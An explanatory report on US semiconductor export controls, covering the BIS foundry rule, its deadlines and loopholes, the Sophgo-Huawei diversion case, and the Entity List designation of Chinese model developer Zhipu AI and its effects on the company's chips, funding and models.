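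Six days before the deadline, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved it to 31 December 2026. BIS said that companies needed more time to apply and that it needed more time to process applications. It expected the extension to lead to 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers.

As of early December 2026, the new deadline appears to remain in force, so authorised designers can still vouch for their chips without having applied. From January, how long a designer keeps its status without BIS approval will depend on when it applied. One that applied on 1 October 2026 would lose its status on 30 March 2027, while one that applied on 31 December would keep it until 29 June. This gave designers a reason to wait, which could leave BIS with a rush of applications at the end of the year. Under the notice, BIS must receive applications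 by 31 December, but the regulation sets no final date and seems to allow later ones.

### What changed when BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS designed the foundry rule to work with the AI Diffusion Rule, which it had issued days earlier. The diffusion rule required a licence to send 3A090.a chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for trade that BIS considered low-risk. The foundry rule tightened two of these exceptions, one for companies in allied countries and one for chip development and production. Both would cover 3A090.a chips only if an approved or authorised designer had designed them.

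In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. Miller Chevalier (2026) confirmed that the foundry rule, which was separate, remained in effect, but it now rested partly on a licence requirement that BIS was not enforcing. BIS (2026) explained in guidance a year later that, for the most powerful chips, the diffusion rule had moved the existing licence requirement for Chinese companies into its own worldwide one. Exporters could therefore wonder whether the requirement for Chinese companies had lapsed too, but BIS said it still applied.

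The presumption therefore had less effect for customers in some countries than in others. A foundry that could not overcome it still needed a licence to supply a Chinese company, but probably did not need one to supply a customer in a country that only the diffusion rule covered, even if it had to treat the chip as 3A090.a.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally withdrew the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026 but kept the exception for chip development and production, according to Morrison Foerster. It also added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but exempted companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States.

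At the same time, BIS closed both packaging routes to many designers. According to 이, a foundry can no longer use them if the designer is located, or has its ultimate parent, in one of those five countries or in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, which include China and Russia. The concern was that Chinese investors could set up a company in Southeast Asia, divide an AI chip into parts that each fell below the transistor limit, and have a Korean or Taiwanese foundry make them. The limit applies to each package separately, so it does not cover the combined transistor count of several packages working together on one circuit board.

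Until then, a Chinese designer that was not on the Entity List could have TSMC make and package a chip with fewer than 30 billion transistors without a licence. This is no longer possible, and Chinese designers cannot get approved or authorised status, so a foundry now needs a licence for any chip it makes for them at 16/14 nanometres or below, whatever its transistor count. This may explain TSMC's reported pause in shipments that month. A designer headquartered in Singapore with no Chinese owners can still apply for approved status, but the foundry needs a licence until BIS grants that status. BIS is taking comments on the new rule until 19 January 2027 and could still revise it.

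### Whether the rule would have stopped Sophgo's order

The original rule would probably have stopped the order that Sophgo reportedly placed. TSMC would have had to presume that a 7-nanometre die was restricted, and all three routes to overcome that presumption would have failed. Sophgo, as a Chinese company, could not have vouched for the die. TSMC probably did not do the packaging, and the approved OSAT list contains no Chinese companies. TSMC would therefore have needed a licence whatever Sophgo had told it about the chip.

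Sophgo could have promised to send the dies to an approved OSAT company. That company would have had to package them and count the transistors, but Huawei needed bare dies that it could package with memory of its choice. The scheme would have worked only if the OSAT company had lied or released the bare dies.

If the die was as powerful as the match with Huawei's processor suggests, the sale already required a licence in 2024. TSMC had difficulty finding this out, and under the new rule it would not need to. The rule also has an advantage over the Entity List because it applies even if BIS has not yet identified the front company. The January rule added less for TSMC than for other foundries because TSMC was already under BIS's November 2024 order.

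The buyer might still have evaded the rule by hiding its identity better. It could have set up a design company in Taiwan and concealed the Chinese ownership. The company could then have claimed authorised status and supplied a false datasheet, which TSMC could have accepted unless the vetting form turned up something suspicious. An order for millions of dies from an unknown firm should have raised suspicion, but a smaller order might not have. BIS would have learned of the sale only from the quarterly report, which is due at the end of August for chips sold on 1 May.

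The December deadline will make this harder, because a front company will have to show BIS its ownership and products. But it will still get authorised status as soon as it applies, and could order chips for up to 180 days before it needs approval.

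## Zhipu AI before and after its listing

BIS listed Zhipu for its AI research. The company makes no chips and had no known part in the Sophgo case. Since the listing, it has adapted its models to Chinese chips, sold shares in Hong Kong and raised billions of dollars. It has also run short of computing power, though the most important US limits on the chips it can buy apply to every Chinese developer.

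### The company in January 2025

Zhipu began in 2019 as a spin-out from Tsinghua University in Beijing. It started work on its GLM (General Language Model) family in 2020 and released GLM-130B, an open Chinese-English model, in 2022. ChatGLM followed in 2023 and GLM-4 in 2024, according to a company statement reproduced in Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI*. The company's chatbot, Zhipu Qingyan, had tens of millions of users in China.

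Zhipu's backers included Tencent and Alibaba, according to TechCentral, and a fund of the Saudi oil company Aramco. Zhipu raised 3 billion yuan in 2024 at a valuation of more than 20 billion yuan ($2.7 billion), according to *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big* (Zhang, 2025). It was China's largest independent developer of general-purpose models by revenue that year, according to Conventus Law, but it was still a small business. It took in 312 million yuan in 2024 and lost almost 3 billion, according to the *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, which it issued as Knowledge Atlas Technology, its English name at the time. About 84 percent of the revenue came from installing models on customers' own computers.

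In May 2024 Zhipu and 15 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Zhipu was the first Chinese company to sign them publicly. The commitments are voluntary and concern managing severe risks from advanced models, so Zhipu's signature is weak evidence of whether it works for the Chinese military.

### Zhipu's reply and a common error

Zhipu rejected BIS's charge that it advances China's military modernisation. On 15 January 2025, before the rule took effect, it said the decision "lacks factual basis". It added that the listing would not materially affect its business, because it had all the core technology for large models.

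The reply does not mention the armed forces or name any customers, so it is only a general denial. BIS had published no facts that Zhipu could have answered in detail. The claim about its business is also narrower than it sounds, because Zhipu had its own models but depended on other companies for chips.

Zhipu was more cautious in the prospectus for its Hong Kong share sale in December 2025. It told investors that being on the Entity List restricted its access to goods, software and technology under US jurisdiction, and that it could not be sure its new compliance measures were sufficient. It also wrote that BIS had listed the company "and nine of our subsidiaries". This confirms that Nanjing Zhihu was a subsidiary, although it was the only one of the ten listed companies whose name and address showed no link to Zhipu.

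Some commentary overstates the legal effect of the listing. Geopolitechs, for example, reported that Zhipu had received a footnote 4 designation. In the Federal Register, the licence column for all ten companies reads only "For all items subject to the EAR", with no footnote. The mistake may come from the Sophgo rule, which does use the footnote.

Other governments can restrict foreign-made goods that the US rule leaves out. *Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology Co., Ltd* (2026), a page in a sanctions database, shows the company on a Taiwanese export-control list as well as the American one. A server maker in Taiwan may therefore need its own government's permission to supply Zhipu.

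The same page shows that Zhipu was still on the US list on 29 April 2026. Zhipu does not appear to have announced any request for removal. In June 2026 it founded a wholly owned software subsidiary, Zhejiang Zhipu Xinpian, with registered capital of 450 million yuan, according to Sina's *智谱AI于浙江成立智谱新篇科技公司* (2026). While the affiliates rule is suspended, Zhipu's ownership alone does not bring the subsidiary under the Entity List.

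### Evidence of state and military ties

There is good public evidence that Zhipu has close ties to the Chinese state, but much less evidence that it works for the military. The fullest account of the state ties is OpenAI's *Chinese Progress at the Front*, which Reuters (2025) dated to 25 June 2025. OpenAI reported that Zhipu had received more than $1.4 billion in state-backed investment and "numerous" government procurement contracts. It also reported that Zhipu helped to set national technical standards and that its leaders often met Communist Party officials, including Premier Li Qiang.

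OpenAI described Zhipu's offers to governments and state-owned firms in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and Kenya. The offers included national language models and ready-made hardware developed with Huawei. OpenAI's only claim about the military was the reason BIS had given for listing Zhipu.

OpenAI is also a competitor with a commercial interest in presenting Zhipu as a threat. Its post compared Zhipu's offers with OpenAI's own programme for governments, OpenAI for Countries, and did not break down the $1.4 billion. Even if the figure is right, state investment and civilian contracts are not evidence of military work. In May 2025, for instance, Zhipu won a government contract worth 61 million yuan for city projects in Hangzhou.

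Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes*, a study of generative AI in Chinese military intelligence, comes closer to supporting BIS's claim. The security company judged that the models used for this work "very likely" include Zhipu's, as well as those of DeepSeek and Alibaba and foreign models from Meta and OpenAI.

Military use of a model does not prove that its developer cooperated. Zhipu had released more than 50 open models by January 2025, with over 30 million downloads, according to Zhang. An army unit could have downloaded one without Zhipu's knowledge. BIS's reference to the "development and integration" of AI research suggests that Zhipu played a more active role, but no public evidence confirms this.

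The public evidence about DeepSeek is stronger. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found military procurement documents showing that the Chinese armed forces were adopting DeepSeek's models. Yet DeepSeek is not on the Entity List, because the Trump administration held back the listing that the committee had approved. DeepSeek was also much less well known than Zhipu in January 2025, which may help explain why BIS acted against Zhipu first. Officials may have had classified evidence about Zhipu, but outsiders cannot assess it.

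### Whether Zhipu was the first

Geopolitechs called Zhipu the first Chinese large-language-model company on the Entity List. The Wire China called it the first Chinese AI "unicorn" (a start-up worth at least $1 billion) to be added. That is wrong if it covers all kinds of AI, because SenseTime was a privately owned AI company worth several billion dollars when BIS listed it in 2019.

In 2019, BIS listed SenseTime and the speech-recognition company iFlytek over surveillance in Xinjiang. It also listed Huawei that year, and all three companies later built large language models. The server maker Inspur had already published one when BIS listed it in 2023, so Zhipu was not the first company with a large language model to be added to the list.

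Zhipu seems to be the first company on the Entity List whose main business was general-purpose language models. OODA Loop's *US targets China’s answer to OpenAI with trade blacklisting* more cautiously describes Zhipu as "singled out among China's leading LLM start-ups".

BIS next listed a model developer about ten weeks later, in March 2025, under the Trump administration. It added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit research institute, and the company Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology. The committee judged that they had developed large AI models and advanced chips for military purposes, according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. The academy said it was "shocked" and, like Zhipu, said the decision had no factual basis.

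As of early December 2026, BIS does not appear to have listed any other company that mainly develops language models. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, three of Zhipu's main rivals, are not on the list.

The Pentagon keeps a list of "Chinese Military Companies" that is separate from the Entity List. It added 65 entities in June 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). They included Alibaba and Baidu, which both develop language models. The list keeps companies out of US defence contracts, according to NPR's *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and car maker BYD as aiding Chinese*, but it does not impose an export licence requirement.

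### Chinese chips and the computing shortage

Zhipu's models could run on more than 40 chip platforms by the end of June 2025, according to its prospectus. BIS had listed the company less than six months earlier, so some of this work probably began before the listing. GLM-4.5, released in July 2025, could run on eight Nvidia H20 chips, a weaker model designed for the Chinese market. In August, Zhipu announced that its models also worked on Huawei's Ascend processors. GLM-4.6, released in September, supported chips from Cambricon, another Chinese designer.

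Zhipu then began to tune its models and the chips' software together. It said in its annual results that GLM models now ran about as efficiently on Chinese chips as on the best foreign ones. This is the company's own assessment of inference, or running a finished model for users. Training a new model is harder to move to different hardware, because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks.

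In February 2026 Zhipu ran short of computing power. It had just released GLM-5, and use of AI agents was rising quickly. The company restricted new sign-ups, users complained, and its shares fell 23 percent late in the month. It also raised the price of its subscription for programmers by 30 percent. By March it charged 83 percent more than at the end of 2025 for API access, which lets customers' software call the models directly, and demand still exceeded supply.

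The shortage eased somewhat in the summer. Zhipu reopened its programming subscription on 31 July, again at a higher price, and had newly activated more than 50,000 Chinese AI chips for inference, according to TechNode's *Zhipu’s API User Base Nears 7 Million* (2026), which cited the Chinese outlet LatePost. The report did not name the chips' maker. If Huawei made them all, they would equal about 6 percent of the Ascend processors that Patel and colleagues expected it to ship in 2025, and some might contain dies that TSMC made for Sophgo. In that case, the diversion would have indirectly helped Zhipu.

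Zhipu also seems to rely heavily on rented computing power. Its capital expenditure fell from 462 million yuan in 2024 to 75 million in 2025, while its research and development spending rose by 45 percent to 3.2 billion. In its prospectus, Zhipu warned that it depended on other companies' computing infrastructure and that the US might limit cloud services. Before November 2026, US rules did not generally require a licence to rent computing power to a Chinese company, so renting could reduce the effect of the listing. The new rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies now makes renting harder, at least abroad.

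### Revenue and investors

Zhipu's revenue more than doubled in 2025 to 724 million yuan, but its loss grew to 4.7 billion yuan. In the first half of 2026, its revenue was 954 million yuan ($142 million), nearly five times as much as a year earlier, according to Osawa's *Chinese AI Model Firm Z.ai’s API Sales Surge in First Half*. The Entity List limits what Zhipu can buy but does not stop foreigners from buying its services.

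Zhipu's addition to the Entity List most clearly affected American investors. A US Treasury rule that took effect in January 2025 restricts investment in certain Chinese technology companies. According to the prospectus, Zhipu's work alone would have required American investors only to notify the government. Because Zhipu was on the Entity List, the rule barred them from buying its shares before public trading began, unless an exception applied. Zhipu therefore excluded American investors from its initial share sale.

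Zhipu's Hong Kong share sale raised about HK$4.35 billion, of which 11 large investors had committed HK$2.98 billion in advance. The price of HK$116.20 a share valued the company at HK$51.8 billion ($6.7 billion), according to Caixin's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025). Trading began on 8 January 2026. *Knowledge Atlas Eyes Shanghai's Nasdaq-Style STAR Market After Recent Hong Kong Listing* (2026) reported that within five months the shares had at one point risen more than tenfold. By then Zhipu was also planning to raise up to 15 billion yuan in Shanghai.

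Once the shares were trading, the Treasury rule's exception for public securities applied. In July 2026 Zhipu launched another share offering of about $4 billion, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI launches US$4 billion Hong Kong shares offering* (2026). The price was HK$1,588 to HK$1,698 a share, about 14 times the January price. This time Zhipu included large institutional investors in the United States. The Entity listing had kept out new American money for about a year, when Zhipu was smaller and probably needed it more.

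In September Zhipu raised about $5 billion more, with $2 billion from shares and $3 billion from convertible bonds, according to TechNode's *Z.ai completes around US$5 billion financing for next-generation GLM models* (2026). It plans to spend the money on new models, computing resources and adapting its models to Chinese chips.

US policy may even have helped Zhipu raise money. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its two most advanced models. Quartz (2026) reported that Zhipu's shares rose by as much as 48 percent on the next trading day, as banks became more optimistic about Chinese developers.

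### How much difference the listing made

Zhipu's models have stayed competitive. It released GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, and in September the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, found it the most advanced open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) in cybersecurity. Anthropic judged its cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released to partner organisations in April. On this measure, Zhipu was about four months behind a leading American developer.

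These results do not rule out an effect of US controls, because Zhipu might have done better with more computing power. They also do not separate the effect of the listing from that of the wider controls. The table compares Zhipu with a Chinese developer that is not on the Entity List.

| Activity | Zhipu | Unlisted Chinese developer |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the most powerful AI chips (3A090.a) | Licence required | Licence required |
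| Buying ordinary American chips and servers that no other rule covers | Licence required, with a presumption of denial | No licence required |
| Renting significant computing power from data centres abroad | Advanced chips for the data centre need a licence since November 2026 | Same |
| Raising money from Americans before shares trade publicly | Prohibited, with exceptions | Allowed, notifiable or prohibited, depending on its work |

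Zhipu's shortage in February 2026 is weak evidence that the listing worked. An unlisted Chinese company with the same sudden growth in demand could also have run short, since it could not freely buy Nvidia's best chips either. Zhipu's move to Chinese chips is also weak evidence, because the wider controls gave every Chinese developer a reason to make that change.

Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, is a useful comparison because it also develops large open-weight models but is not on the Entity List. In early December 2026, its Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which put Moonshot ahead of Zhipu on general ability. But Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about two months after Zhipu's GLM-5.3, so Zhipu does not seem to have fallen clearly behind. Zhipu also applied to sell shares in Hong Kong at about the same time as MiniMax,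 which is not on the Entity List either, so being on the list did not close off that source of money.

Comparing a few companies cannot rule out a moderate effect. Moonshot and Zhipu differ in their staff, funding and customers, and neither publishes a full account of the chips it uses. The listing may have made Zhipu's servers more expensive or slowed its purchases without visibly affecting its models. It may also have pushed Zhipu to adopt Chinese chips sooner.

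The listing has probably had only a small effect on Zhipu's models so far. It would matter more if the United States allowed more Nvidia chips into China. Moonshot could then apply for them under the easier terms, while BIS would still presume denial for Zhipu.
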